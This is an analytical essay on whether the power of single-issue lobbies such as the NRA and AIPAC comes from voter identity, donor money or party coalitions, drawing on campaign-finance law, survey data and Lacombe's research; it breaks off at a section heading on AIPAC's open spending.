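# Whether Single-Issue Lobbies Draw Power from Voter Identity or Donor Money

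## How a single-issue lobby can have power, and why its source is disputed

A single-issue lobby is an organisation that judges politicians on one issue and tries to reward or punish them accordingly. The two best-known in the United States are the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes most gun control, and the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which promotes strong American support for Israel. Both have a reputation for getting their way in Congress even when most voters disagree with them or give the issue little thought.

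People disagree about where a single-issue lobby's power comes from. On the identity account, it comes from citizens who take part in politics because of a shared group identity, such as gun owners who see owning guns as part of who they are. On the donor account, it comes from campaign money, given or withheld, and the network of people who give it. On the party account, the lobby gets its way because it belongs to a party's coalition, and the party's politicians act for it without being pressured. The answer matters to anyone who wants to build a new lobby, as some people worried about the dangers of advanced AI are now trying to do.

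The usual example of the puzzle is a Senate vote on 17 April 2013. Four months earlier a gunman had killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed an amendment that, as The Washington Times (2013) described it, would have extended background checks to all internet and gun-show sales while exempting private sales in person. Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013) put support for checks on all gun purchases at 91 percent in January and 83 percent just after the vote. The amendment got 54 votes to 46. Under an agreement noted in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2013) it needed 60, so it failed. (It really had 55 supporters. Harry Reid, the majority leader, switched to "no" at the last minute to keep the right to call the vote again, according to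 Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013).)

That day, President Barack Obama blamed senators' worry that a vocal minority of gun owners would come after them in later elections, according to The Battalion's *US Senate rejects background check amendment* (2013). Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York and co-chair of a gun-control group, blamed the "stranglehold" of special interests in a statement printed in TheBlaze's *U.S. Senate Shoots Down Background Check Amendment* (2013). Explanations resembling the identity account and the donor account had therefore both appeared within hours of the vote. The party account could also explain the result, since ProPublica counted 41 of 45 Republicans voting no and 48 of 53 Democrats voting yes.

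The measure's defeat is somewhat less puzzling than the 90 percent figure makes it seem. When Gallup asked about the Senate measure rather than the general idea, 65 percent said the Senate should have passed it. The 60-vote threshold also accounts for much of the defeat, and it blocked a measure that gun-rights groups wanted too. That amendment, which would have made states honour each other's concealed-carry permits, failed that afternoon with 57 votes, three more than background checks got. The day's votes are therefore evidence of power to block a change, which takes only 41 senators, but not of power to pass one. Still, the background-check measure failed even though about two-thirds of the public wanted it passed.

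### What a lobby can do to a legislator

A lobby's most direct threat to an incumbent is that its supporters will vote against them, which matters most in primaries, where few people vote. Willing supporters can also knock on doors, write letters and fill town-hall meetings, which costs the lobby little. With money, a lobby can contribute to candidates' campaigns and pay for its own advertising.

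A lobby's advertising does not have to mention its issue. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, described AIPAC paying for ads about immigration and affordability in Illinois primaries, and super PACs with cryptocurrency and AI money doing much the same elsewhere. A lobby with money can therefore punish a politician over an issue that hardly any voters are thinking about.

Lobbies can also influence legislators by giving them information. Legislators are often unsure which votes their constituents will punish, and a group with members in the district may know better than they do. The political scientist John Mark Hansen built a theory of lobbying on this idea. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) summarises his theory and then offers another, in which lobbyists mostly supply labour. They draft legislation, count votes and write policy analysis for legislators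 who already agree with them but are short of time, which lets those legislators get more done on the lobby's issue.

Any of these tools can also work through fear alone. A senator who expects many angry letters or a well-financed opponent may give way before either appears.

### The legal channels for money

Federal law tightly caps some of these payments and leaves others unlimited. The oldest channel is the political action committee (PAC), which collects money from individuals and gives it to candidates. In the election cycle that ended on 3 November 2026, an established PAC that gives to several candidates could give each of them $5,000 per election, according to *Contribution limits*, a guide from the Federal Election Commission, which administers these rules. An individual could give $3,500. Primaries and general elections count separately, so a PAC could usually give each candidate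 $10,000 in total, and an individual $7,000. Only the individual limit is adjusted for inflation, which happens every two years.

Conduit giving lets a PAC legally deliver more money to a candidate than it could give from its own funds. A supporter picks a candidate and sends the contribution through a group, which must forward it within ten days. FEC's *Earmarked contributions* (2018) explains that the gift always counts against the supporter's own limit, and also against the group's limit if the group directs or controls the choice of candidate. A thousand supporters giving the individual maximum could therefore put $3.5 million into one primary campaign through a PAC that can itself give only $5,000, and the candidate learns which group sent the money. Corporations and super PACs may not act as conduits.

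Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not limit contributions to a group that makes only independent expenditures. The FEC (2010) defines these as payments for messages that openly urge the election or defeat of a candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with any candidate or party. A super PAC may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates. Petry put independent expenditures in a single Kentucky House primary in 2026 at over $25 million, the equivalent of more than 5,000 PAC cheques of the maximum size. Super PACs are also less separate from campaigns than the FEC's definition implies. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, two Republican candidates each set up a joint fundraising committee that listed a friendly super PAC among its recipients, an arrangement the FEC has allowed since 2024.

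Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can pass the money on. The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as its donor, as the Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money 'security blanket'* describes. Legum's *$1.4 billion in dark money* (2026) calculates that such nonprofits had put $1.4 billion into the 2026 midterms by about two weeks before election day, through gifts to super PACs and direct spending. This was more than six times the 2018 figure. Anyone testing whether a lobby's power comes from donor money is therefore working with incomplete records, and the gap has grown.

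Since a Supreme Court ruling of 30 June 2026, parties may spend without limit in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling did not change the limits on individuals and PACs, but it probably makes a place inside a party's coalition more valuable.

### Salience, and the trouble with organising

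Voters differ in their opinion on an issue and in its salience, meaning how much it weighs in their vote. Salience can matter more to politicians than opinion because each voter has only one vote to cast over dozens of issues. Suppose 80 of every 100 voters in a state favour background checks and 20 oppose them, but only 2 of the 80 would change their vote over the issue, while 6 of the 20 would. Political scientists call those 6 an intense minority. A senator who backs checks keeps the 2 votes and loses the 6.

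In 2013, guns were a modestly more salient issue for supporters of gun rights than for supporters of gun control. In Pew Research Center's *Broad Support for Renewed Background Checks Bill, Skepticism about Its Chances* (2013), 41 percent of people who put gun rights first said they would reject a candidate who agreed with them on most issues but not on guns, compared with 31 percent of those who put gun control first. The two groups were about the same size, so this comes to roughly 20 percent of the public against 16. Many of the people behind this gap were not swing voters. Conservative Republicans were especially likely to call guns a deal-breaker (47 percent), and most of them would presumably have voted Republican anyway.

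The gap in giving was much wider. A quarter of gun-rights supporters had at some point given money to a group active on the issue, compared with 6 percent of gun-control supporters. In the previous six months, 12 percent of gun-rights supporters and 3 percent of gun-control supporters had given, while the two sides had contacted officials at nearly the same rate (11 percent and 9 percent). These figures make it hard to separate the identity and donor accounts fully. A quarter of a camp that includes nearly half the country is not a donor elite, and some of a lobby's money comes from how strongly its supporters feel about the issue.

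People who care about an issue will not necessarily organise around it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when everyone shares a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) illustrate this with two ordinary citizens facing one wealthy opponent who lobbies. The citizens' chance of winning is one half if one of them lobbies and two-thirds if both do. Winning is worth 12 to each citizen, and lobbying costs 7. A citizen who lobbies alone expects a benefit of 6, which is less than the cost, so neither starts. If both lobbied, each would expect a benefit of 8 and a net gain of 1, but either could expect 6 at no cost by staying home while the other lobbied.

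This most affects large groups whose members each have little at stake. Melnick gives the example of people who want clean air. Each gains a little from regulation, while the costs fall on a few companies that are already organised. The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned the idea into a scheme that sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or dispersed, as Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* explains. Background checks impose costs on an identifiable group, gun buyers and sellers, and spread a benefit over everyone. Wilson called this pattern entrepreneurial politics, because such a policy usually needs an energetic advocate to act for beneficiaries who will not organise themselves.

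The scheme also helps explain why defenders organise more easily than seekers. People who already have something know what they personally stand to lose. Gun owners also meet one another at ranges, clubs and shops, while the people whom a background check would save can't know in advance who they are. Defenders usually need less from Congress too, because a bill that fails a single vote leaves the law unchanged.

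None of this fully solves Olson's problem for gun owners. They are a very large group, and any one of them could leave the letter-writing to the rest. The identity and donor accounts are in effect different answers to this problem. If owning guns is part of who someone is, they get some satisfaction from defending it, which makes free riding less appealing. On the donor account, a lobby can rely on a smaller number of people rich and committed enough to pay for the work themselves, instead of on the mass of sympathisers.

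### Why the power is hard to see

Legislators who get a lobby's money generally vote its way, but this is weak evidence that the money changed their votes, because lobbies choose whom to pay. Hall and Deardorff review decades of research in which PACs gave most to legislators who already agreed with them, and lobbyists spent most of their time with allies. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, cite newer studies with the same pattern. A senator who takes NRA money and votes against background checks might have voted that way without it. The influence of voters is also hard to isolate, because a state full of gun owners tends to elect senators who like guns and need no pressure.

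Win rates are also a poor measure. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, found that in House elections from 1984 to 1990, PACs that gave to both parties gave mainly to candidates who won by wide margins. A lobby that backs safe incumbents will have a high win rate but may not have changed any result.

Deterrence is even harder to measure, because it leaves no record of payment. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a lobby gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses to support its policy. Refusing would cost her $2,000 and hand her opponent $10,000, so she behaves as though the lobby had offered her $12,000. The weaker candidate gets nothing, but he is also under threat, and the lobby wins about as much support from him as a gift of $8,000 would have bought. The public record shows only the $2,000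 gift. Chamon and Kaplan offer this to explain why industries appear to gain so much from such small contributions. Federal protection was worth over $1 billion to American sugar producers in 1998, for example, while the industry's PACs gave $2.8 million in that two-year cycle.

The model covers groups that care about one policy and not about who wins, so it fits some lobbies better than others. Chamon and Kaplan put the gun lobby in a different class. They assume that candidates cannot credibly change their position on guns, so the lobby's money can help an ally win a close race but cannot change an opponent's position. A lobby with friends in both parties, like AIPAC, looks closer to the kind of group the model describes. The legal limit on contributions also caps the size of the threat in the model. The data come from long before super PACs, which can spend against a candidate without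 that limit. Threats can now far exceed $10,000, but it is no easier to tell from the public record whether they worked.

Fear of voters is just as invisible. If senators believe gun owners will punish them for supporting gun control, they vote against it, and nobody learns whether gun owners would have punished them.

### What each account predicts

Since a lobby's ordinary successes fit all of the accounts, the better evidence comes from moments when something changes.

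| What changes | Identity account | Donor account | Party account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lobby's money falls | Little happens while supporters still vote, write and volunteer | Support erodes, first among legislators who face expensive races | Little happens while the lobby stays in the coalition |
| Voters change their minds | General opinion matters little; a smaller or less committed core of supporters weakens the lobby | Little happens while donors keep giving and the issue has low salience | A party moves when its own voters and activists move, and the other party need not follow |
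| An election draws near | Legislators who privately disagree with the intense minority move towards it | Legislators move towards the lobby according to the money they need or fear | Votes stay about the same |

The predictions about money and voters are easiest to tell apart when only one of the two changes. If gun owners lose interest, they will also stop donating, so both accounts would expect the lobby to decline. Reputation complicates the timing, because legislators may fear a lobby for years after it has lost the means to hurt them.

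Election dates are useful for testing the identity and donor accounts because a lobby cannot change them. Both accounts predict that senators will become more willing to side with a lobby as their next election approaches, unless they are retiring. The predictions differ when two senators have received the same contributions but one faces voters sooner. If that senator sides with the lobby more often, the difference is hard to attribute to money already given, though fear of money still to come could explain it. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues made this comparison using Senate votes on guns from 1993 to 2010.

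## The case that gun-rights power rests on owner identity

Comparing senators by their election dates can show whether they respond to gun owners, but not why some gun owners are so politically active. The most developed explanation comes from the political scientist Matthew Lacombe, in the article "The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners" (2019) and the book *Firepower* (2021). Lacombe argues in the book that the NRA's power comes from its ability to shape how its supporters see politics and then get them to act, rather than from the behind-the-scenes work, such as lobbying and campaign support, that most research on lobbies examines.

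In a 2018 Columbia Journalism Review interview, *What can we learn from decades of NRA editorials?*, Lacombe called a group's identity and ideology its "ideational resources", in contrast to its financial ones. Money mostly buys private influence, such as access to a legislator, while an identity works in public through large numbers of people who vote, write and call. Lacombe also thought the money explanation discouraged supporters of gun control, because people who believe the NRA has bought Congress may see no point in getting involved if they don't have the money to do the same.

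### Owning a gun and being a gun owner

Lacombe's argument draws on social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people get part of their sense of themselves from groups they belong to, such as a nation, a religion or an occupation. Because they want to think well of themselves, they want to think well of these groups too, and they do this partly by comparing them favourably with other groups.

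Even a trivial distinction can lead people to favor their own group. In experiments published in 1971, Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they had been split into two groups by something minor, such as which of two painters they preferred. The boys then awarded more money to anonymous members of their own group. Some passed up a choice that would have given their own group more because it would have given the other group even more.

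According to the theory, people can experience a threat to their group as a threat to themselves, which is useful to a lobby. Someone who merely owns a shotgun can judge a background-check bill by how much trouble it would cause, usually not much, but someone who identifies as a gun owner may take it as an accusation. That gives them a reason to write to a senator themselves instead of leaving it to others.

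Owning a gun does not automatically give someone this identity. In Gun Culture 2.0's *Golfers, Gun Owners, and Social Identity* (2020), the sociologist David Yamane draws a parallel with religion. The share of Americans who state no religious preference doubled in the 1990s and kept rising, although many of them still hold religious beliefs. One explanation is that moderates and liberals did not want a label they associated with the Christian Right. Some people who own guns could likewise avoid calling themselves gun owners because of what they think the term implies.

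### How the NRA builds the identity and uses it

On Lacombe's account, the NRA starts by giving gun ownership a social meaning. Its magazine, *American Rifleman*, has for decades described gun owners as a particular kind of person. Yamane's *On "The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners" by the National Rifle Association* (Gun Culture 2.0) lists the ten most common compliments that Lacombe found: law-abiding, peaceable, patriotic, courageous, honest, average citizen, ordinary citizen, brave, freedom-loving and reputable. Few of these are inherently about guns, and the magazine mostly praised owners' character and citizenship rather than their marksmanship or knowledge of the outdoors.

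The editorials also cast others as opponents of gun owners, especially politicians, the media and lawyers. *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, a 2018 summary of the project from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, lists "fanatic", "hysterical" and "Communist" as typical words for supporters of regulation.

The NRA spreads this picture to gun owners through its magazine and its shooting and training programmes. *American Rifleman* had a circulation of more than 1.9 million in 2018, and the programmes drew over a million participants a year as of 2017 (Lacombe, Good Authority, 2017). The programmes teach gun handling along with the NRA's ideas about what a gun owner is, so people who sign up for practical reasons can also encounter its politics.

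This gives the NRA's member services a different purpose from the one Olson's theory would suggest. Olson thought large groups could recruit by offering private benefits only to members, and the NRA has offered several, including discounts from other companies. When some members stood to lose discounts in 2018, a former NRA lobbyist doubted that they would leave. UT News' *Why Boycotting the NRA Will Never Work* (2018) recounts that he told The Washington Post nobody joined to save money at Hertz, and compared joining to "making a religious commitment". A former lobbyist is not a neutral source, and both explanations could be partly right. A discount might lead someone to join, and years of reading the magazine might then change how they see themselves.

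Once gun owners see themselves as a group, the NRA can present regulation as an attack on that group and then tell members how to respond. It argues that a gun law will disarm law-abiding people and leave them unable to defend themselves and their country. It makes this argument more often than the argument that the law will not reduce crime, which people with no attachment to guns could also accept.

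In a 2002 editorial, Wayne LaPierre, then the NRA's executive vice president, appealed to gun owners' shared identity to rally them against a bill from a bipartisan group of senators that would require background checks at gun shows. He described the people it would affect as "peaceable Americans" engaged in "innocent, honest commerce" and its supporters as "our enemies". He warned that the bill "will ultimately touch every one of us" and ended by asking readers to write, call or email their senators and representatives.

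As *A Culmination and a Crossroads* (Lacombe, 2021) explains, mobilising people this way depends on members feeling threatened, but every victory makes the threat less believable. A group that usually wins therefore has a reason to exaggerate the dangers or find new ones. Defeats can help. The NRA thrived after Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968 and again after the Brady Law and the assault weapons ban in the 1990s, because it could use each law as proof that gun owners needed defending.

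### Eighty years of editorials and letters

To test this, Lacombe collected the editorials that *American Rifleman* published between 1930 and 2008. He scanned 55 to 60 years of the magazine from copies borrowed through his university library and photographed the rest at the NRA's headquarters. For comparison, he gathered more than 3,200 letters to the editor about guns from the same period, drawn from *The New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* and the *Arizona Republic*.

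The book's online appendix, *Coding Rules and Examples*, explains how Lacombe analysed the editorials. He used a topic model, which sorts texts by words that tend to occur together, to identify 422 of the 872 editorials as at least two-thirds about gun control. He then recorded whether each one praised gun owners or disparaged their opponents, whether it discussed a law in terms of gun owners' values and way of life, whether it portrayed gun owners as under threat, and whether it asked readers to act. He did not treat criminals as opponents, so an editorial that only condemned armed robbers would not count as using identity language.

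To check the original coding, a research assistant coded a random tenth of the editorials and letters. The two sets of codes matched 86 percent of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. The categories are therefore reasonably clear, though applying them still takes judgement.

About 80 percent of the editorials about gun control promoted a gun-owner identity, and nearly three-quarters presented regulation as an attack on that identity. Nearly two-thirds of the letters against gun control also used identity language, such as describing gun owners as patriotic or courageous and their opponents as radicals or elitists. Most of the letters discussed how gun laws would harm gun owners' values and way of life.

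Supporters of gun control were less likely than opponents to write as members of a group. Far fewer than half of their letters used identity language, and those that did usually attacked the NRA instead of praising a group the writer belonged to. Fewer than a quarter mentioned how gun laws would affect the writer's own identity.

Lacombe also found that the themes of pro-gun letters changed over the decades along with those of the NRA's editorials, and that the NRA's favourite compliments appeared in its editorials before gun owners used them in letters. This timing is his main evidence that the NRA shaped the identity rather than just describing it.

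In the appendix, Lacombe modelled which editorials asked readers to act. For an editorial that discusses policy and uses identity language, the model's coefficients imply about a 13 percent chance of a call to action if the editorial portrays no threat, and about 51 percent if it does. Identity language made a much smaller difference, which could easily be due to chance. Without it, the 51 percent would fall only to about 40 percent.

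This result suggests that the NRA's immediate tool for mobilising people is threat, but it does not contradict Lacombe's theory. If readers have absorbed the identity over many years, an editorial can rely on it without restating it. Identity language was also so common that there were few editorials without it to compare. The model describes only what the NRA wrote, not how many readers did as it asked.

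### How far the letters support the argument

Lacombe studied letters to newspapers about guns because he wanted to study ordinary citizens who are politically engaged. He pointed out to Columbia Journalism Review that polls are bad at measuring how strongly people feel, whereas anyone who writes a letter presumably cares about the subject. The letters are therefore useful for learning how active opponents of gun control think. But people who write such letters are unusual, so the letters can't show how common the identity is, and they are a poor guide to the roughly three in ten American adults who own a gun.

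Editors are another possible source of bias, since they decided which letters to print. They may have preferred colourful letters, or ones that matched their idea of a gun owner, which could inflate the amount of identity language on the pro-gun side. This bias would not so easily explain the timing, because editors at four newspapers in different parts of the country would have had to keep changing their preferences to follow an NRA magazine.

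Another problem is that the coding rules treat the two sides differently. A letter against gun control counts as identity-based if it discusses a law's effect on the values or way of life of gun owners in general. A letter for gun control counts only if it discusses the effect on the writer. An opponent who writes that a law would leave families defenceless qualifies, while a supporter who writes that it would save other people's children does not. Gun laws directly affect gun owners, whereas most supporters of those laws argue on behalf of strangers, so part of this gap would exist even if nobody had a gun-owner identity. The gap in identity language is more convincing because that measure counts praise for one's own side and attacks on the other in the same way for both.

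People could also copy the NRA's words without sharing its identity. The NRA asked members to act, and a busy member might borrow phrases from an editorial because they were handy. A senator reading the mail might not care why the writers used those phrases. But because convenience could explain the wording, the letters are better evidence that the NRA could mobilise people than of how those people saw themselves.

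The hardest objection to answer is that the NRA may have been echoing an identity that already existed. Lacombe partly concedes this, writing in Good Authority that the NRA "surely co-opted and expanded" existing themes, such as those from rural life and military service. But he claims that the NRA combined these separate ideas into one identity, spread it and attached it to politics.

The timing evidence partly supports him. If the NRA were only repeating what gun owners already said, its words should not keep appearing first. But the editorials and letters could both have been following another source, such as conservative politicians or other gun magazines, and a professional writer with a monthly column would probably pick up a new theme sooner than the average letter writer. Actual proposals to restrict guns may also have united owners, with or without the NRA.

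Evidence from outside newspapers supports the same conclusion as the letters, though it can't show who influenced whom. Social Impact Review's *Loaded Politics* describes 2020 interviews with gun sellers across the United States, who made sense of politics using ideas the NRA had long promoted. No editor selected these people, but they were all conservatives who sold guns for a living. Melzer's *Gun Crusaders*, a study of the NRA and its members, depicts members who feel they are losing a way of life and a definition of manhood. The NRA may have encouraged that feeling, but it probably wasn't the only cause.

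The NRA probably strengthened and politicised gun owners' identity, but it is much less certain that the NRA created it. The difference may not matter for explaining votes in Congress, since a senator has the same reason to fear angry gun owners wherever their anger came from, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to copy the NRA. Other groups might be able to do something similar if the NRA could build the identity mostly through a magazine and some courses, but far fewer could if it needed millions of people who already hunted, shot and socialised together.

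Lacombe was unsure that supporters of gun control could create an identity of their own. He thought they would do better to appeal to identities people already had, as Moms Demand Action does with mothers.

### What surveys add

Surveys can reach gun owners who never write to newspapers and, unlike the letters, can separate gun-owner identity from gun ownership. In *Gun Ownership as a Social Identity*, Lacombe, Howat and Rothschild (2019) adapted questions that psychologists use to measure attachment to a group. They used a survey they ran on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and a Pew Research Center survey of gun owners.

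Lacombe and colleagues found that people who had contact with the NRA or took part in gun-related social activities tended to identify more strongly as gun owners. Those who identified more strongly were more opposed to gun regulation, considered the issue more important and were more willing to act against new laws. These relationships held after the researchers accounted for whether people owned guns.

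Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans, but the Pew survey, from 2017, was designed to be. In Pew Research Center's *Among gun owners, NRA members have a unique set of views*, 19 percent of gun owners said they belonged to the NRA. They differed sharply from other owners:

| Share of gun owners | NRA members | Other owners |
|---|---|---|
| Call owning a gun very important to their overall identity | 45% | 20% |
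| Call owning a gun essential to their personal freedom | 92% | 70% |
| Have ever contacted an official about gun policy | 46% | 15% |
| Did so in the past 12 months | 24% | 5% |

These figures imply that NRA members, less than a fifth of gun owners, made up slightly more than half of the owners who had contacted an official about guns in the past year. A small group really does produce much of the political activity. (Pew did not ask which side they took, so some may have contacted officials in favour of gun control.)

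The figures on identity give less support to the idea that it depends on the NRA. About a quarter of all gun owners, or roughly one American adult in thirteen, called owning a gun very important to their identity. Because most gun owners are not NRA members, about two-thirds of this group were outside the organization. Some may have been former members or have taken its courses, but the identity extends well beyond the NRA's membership.

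If the 19 percent of gun owners who told Pew they belonged to the NRA had all been members, the organization would have had around 14 million, but at the time it claimed about five million. Many of those respondents had probably let their membership lapse or never paid dues. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the NRA's actual membership, but it suggests that millions of people thought of themselves as belonging anyway, as we would expect if the identity account is right.

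The higher activity of NRA members does not by itself show that the NRA's efforts worked, as Lacombe infers, because people who already care about guns are more likely to join. About half of the self-described members owned five or more guns, compared with a quarter of other owners. The link between contact with the NRA and a stronger gun-owner identity has the same weakness. A better test than a one-off survey would follow similar gun owners over time, some of whom joined and some of whom didn't, or compare people who received the magazine with otherwise similar people who did not.

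Gun-owner identity certainly overlaps with Republican identity, and could be just another name for it. In Pew's survey, 77 percent of NRA members were Republicans or leaned that way, compared with 58 percent of other gun owners. The podcast host Grossmann describes research by Mark Joslyn and colleagues which found that owners and non-owners have grown further apart in presidential elections. The NRA's alliance with the Republican Party has probably tied the two identities more closely together.

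Gun-owner identity and party identity don't appear to be the same thing. In the appendix to *Firepower*, Lacombe used Pew's data to predict how strongly gun owners identified as such. Party, ideology, evangelical religion, age, education, region and several other characteristics together explained only about 18 percent of the variation, so someone's party is a weak guide to how much being a gun owner matters to them. Among owners of the same party and ideology, those with a stronger gun identity also approved of Donald Trump more.

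### More recent measurements

Later studies also suggest that ownership alone is a weak measure of political commitment. Middlewood, Finnell and Vegter (*Political Behavior*, 2024) found that gun owners did not differ meaningfully from non-owners in their support for democracy.

*Christian Nationalism, Gun Owner Identity, and Support for Political Violence* (Haider-Markel, Vegter and Walker, 2026) used a nationally representative 2021 survey of American adults to measure both gun ownership and gun-owner identity. Gun owners were more likely than others to support political violence, but how strongly people identified as gun owners was a better predictor than whether they owned a gun. Christian nationalism, the belief that American and Christian identity belong together, was associated with much greater support for violence among people with a strong gun-owner identity but made no difference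 among those with a weak one.

This is only indirect evidence about the NRA's power, because approving of violence in a survey is very different from writing to a senator. But here a second group of researchers, using different data, also found that identity predicts political attitudes better than gun ownership does.

The group that reacts to gun laws may include people without guns. Haider-Markel told KU News, in *Christian nationalists more likely to oppose gun regulations and support political violence*, that Christian nationalists who own no guns still see gun owners as part of their own group. They also oppose gun regulation far more than the typical non-owner does. Counting gun owners could therefore overstate the constituency, because most owners lack a strong gun-owner identity, or understate it, because some non-owners side with those who have one.

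*Gun ownership for political protection or armed political expression* compares national surveys from January 2023 and January 2025, in which gun owners rated the importance of ten possible reasons for having a gun. These questions can't show whether gun-owner identity has grown or shrunk since Pew asked about it in 2017, because they measure motives, and someone can keep a gun for protection without thinking of themselves as a gun owner in Lacombe's sense.

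### From active gun owners to votes in Congress

There is strong evidence that committed gun owners are unusually active, but it is less clear how much more active they are than supporters of gun control. According to Lacombe, letters and calls to Congress from NRA members far outnumbered those from the other side in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2013. But in Pew's 2013 survey, nearly equal shares of the two sides had recently contacted an official. Both findings could be true, because Pew asked whether people had made contact, not how often. The people who wrote most may also have been concentrated in the NRA, which was a small part of the gun-rights camp.

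This activity does not by itself show that gun owners changed what Congress did. In *Weaponized Group Identities and the Health of Democracy* (2021), Lacombe credits gun owners' intensity and the NRA's ability to mobilise them with consistently defeating proposed regulations. But by his own account, letters from NRA members far outnumbered letters for gun control in the 1960s, and Congress still passed the Gun Control Act. The letters may have weakened that law. They may also have coincided with victories that had other causes, such as the 60-vote threshold in 2013.

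Some NRA members support laws that the NRA fights. In Pew's 2017 survey, 52 percent of Republican NRA members supported background checks for private gun sales, as did 75 percent of Republican gun owners outside the NRA. If members like these stay quiet, legislators will hear mainly from the rest and may think gun owners are more united than they are. Members who support the idea in a survey may also turn against it once the NRA describes a particular bill as an attack on gun owners. Either would help the NRA, but in the first case its power depends partly on legislators misjudging their voters.

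The NRA relies on deterrence, so it benefits when legislators believe in the power of its voters, whether or not that belief is correct. In February 2018, its lobbying arm used its website to promote National Review's *The NRA Is Not Your Typical Interest Group* (2018), which argued that the NRA's members cared about ideology, not money, and "vote in droves". This argument is close to Lacombe's conclusion and may well be correct.

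The editorials, letters and surveys also don't rule out an important role for money, because none of them measures what the NRA spent or what legislators did in return. Gun-owner identity can itself be a source of money. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Lacombe, who had joined the NRA for his research, received many emails warning that gun rights were under attack and asking for a donation.

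## The case that donor money is the source of power

AIPAC could never have relied on a mass following like the NRA's. When it began organising nationally in the 1980s, Jews made up less than 3 percent of Americans, lived mostly in nine states and voted overwhelmingly for Democrats. Most members of Congress had few Jewish constituents, yet AIPAC won support in both parties and in almost every state. On the donor account, this was possible because people can give money to any race in the country, including those where they cannot vote.

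### Steering money without a PAC

The "PAC" in AIPAC stands for "Public Affairs Committee", and for most of its history the group had no political action committee and gave candidates no money. *Friends of Israel* (Bruck, 2014), a New Yorker article that draws heavily on former officials and legislators, describes how it influenced elections anyway. Thomas Dine, who became AIPAC's executive director in 1980, sent young staff members to look for Jews in states with few Jewish residents. In Lubbock, Texas, they found nine who were willing to meet. AIPAC eventually had a group of activists for each of the 435 House districts. It also tried to find every member of Congress a contact with similar interests, so that a congressman who rode a Harley-Davidson would hear from another Harley rider.

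Dine decided that influence also required fundraising. AIPAC helped to set up dozens of pro-Israel PACs, most with generic names such as Heartland Political Action Committee. They had no formal tie to AIPAC, but Bruck reports that AIPAC members often led them and looked to the organisation for direction. AIPAC assessed politicians' votes and statements, and the PACs had these assessments when they decided whom to fund. According to Outlook India's *Blinded by Israel, Visionless in Gaza*, 36 pro-Israel PACs gave candidates $3.14 million in the 2004 elections, and individual donors gave many millions more.

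Some of the individual donations were bundled. A former member told Bruck that AIPAC would pick, say, a dentist in Boise, and tell people in New York and other cities to send him their cheques. The dentist would then give the local congressman a large sum, and the congressman would return his calls. The donors in New York got little of the credit, so AIPAC had to teach them what the former member called "discipline".

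Dine estimated that AIPAC members supplied 10 to 15 percent of a typical congressional campaign's budget in the 1980s and 1990s. That would be a large share for one foreign-policy issue, but Dine built the system himself, and his estimate is hard to check because the gifts looked like any other individual contributions.

The system gave Republicans a reason to cooperate even though most Jews would never vote for them. AIPAC members promised that a Republican who took the right positions would count as a "friendly incumbent", whom they would not abandon for a Democrat. They kept this promise in a hard case. In 1988 an Orthodox Jewish Democrat challenged Senator Lowell Weicker of Connecticut, a Republican who had consistently voted AIPAC's way, and Weicker still got most of the money from Jewish donors. (He lost.)

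AIPAC's allies worked against politicians it considered unfriendly. In 1982 Robert Asher, a Chicago businessman on AIPAC's board, wrote to scores of friends asking for cheques for Dick Durbin, an unknown who was running against Representative Paul Findley, a supporter of the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat. Durbin won. Two years later Senator Charles Percy of Illinois lost his seat after AIPAC's affiliates turned against him, and Dine announced that American politicians "got the message".

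### How a few defeats can affect many votes

Brian Baird, a Democrat who represented a district in Washington State until 2011, told Bruck that money connected to AIPAC came to about $200,000 in each of his races. He assumed that if he opposed the lobby, a similar sum would go to his opponent, making the difference $400,000. Chamon and Kaplan's model of campaign threats uses the same arithmetic. Baird also said the money came with advice about language, and he learned not to say "occupied territories".

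A lobby's threat to unseat a member of Congress becomes more believable when another member loses. After Senator Roger Jepsen of Iowa switched sides to support a sale of radar planes to Saudi Arabia, AIPAC worked against him and he lost in 1984. Senator Alan Cranston said the defeat had "sort of struck terror into the hearts of senators about switching", according to Mearsheimer and Walt's *The Blind Man and the Elephant in the Room* (2009).

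A lobby that can afford only two or three expensive campaigns in each election can still worry hundreds of members, because it will probably target the critics who stand out most and look easiest to beat. A member can therefore stay fairly safe by being no more critical than colleagues are, and if everyone reasons this way, the lobby has few people to punish. This also makes the threat fragile, since no lobby can afford to punish a hundred members who defect together. Michigan Public's *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns* (2026) reports that over 100 House Democrats did so in a July 2026 vote on aid to Israel.

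J Street, a rival pro-Israel group that favours a Palestinian state, has long argued that the danger of crossing AIPAC is exaggerated. Its director of government affairs called it "a myth" that doing so would bring a member of Congress a well-funded opponent whose money would make a difference. He pointed to Jan Schakowsky, a Chicago Democrat who won easily in 2010 although people associated with AIPAC had raised money for her opponent. But she represented a safe liberal district, so her win would not have reassured a member in a close race.

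### Why AIPAC began to spend openly

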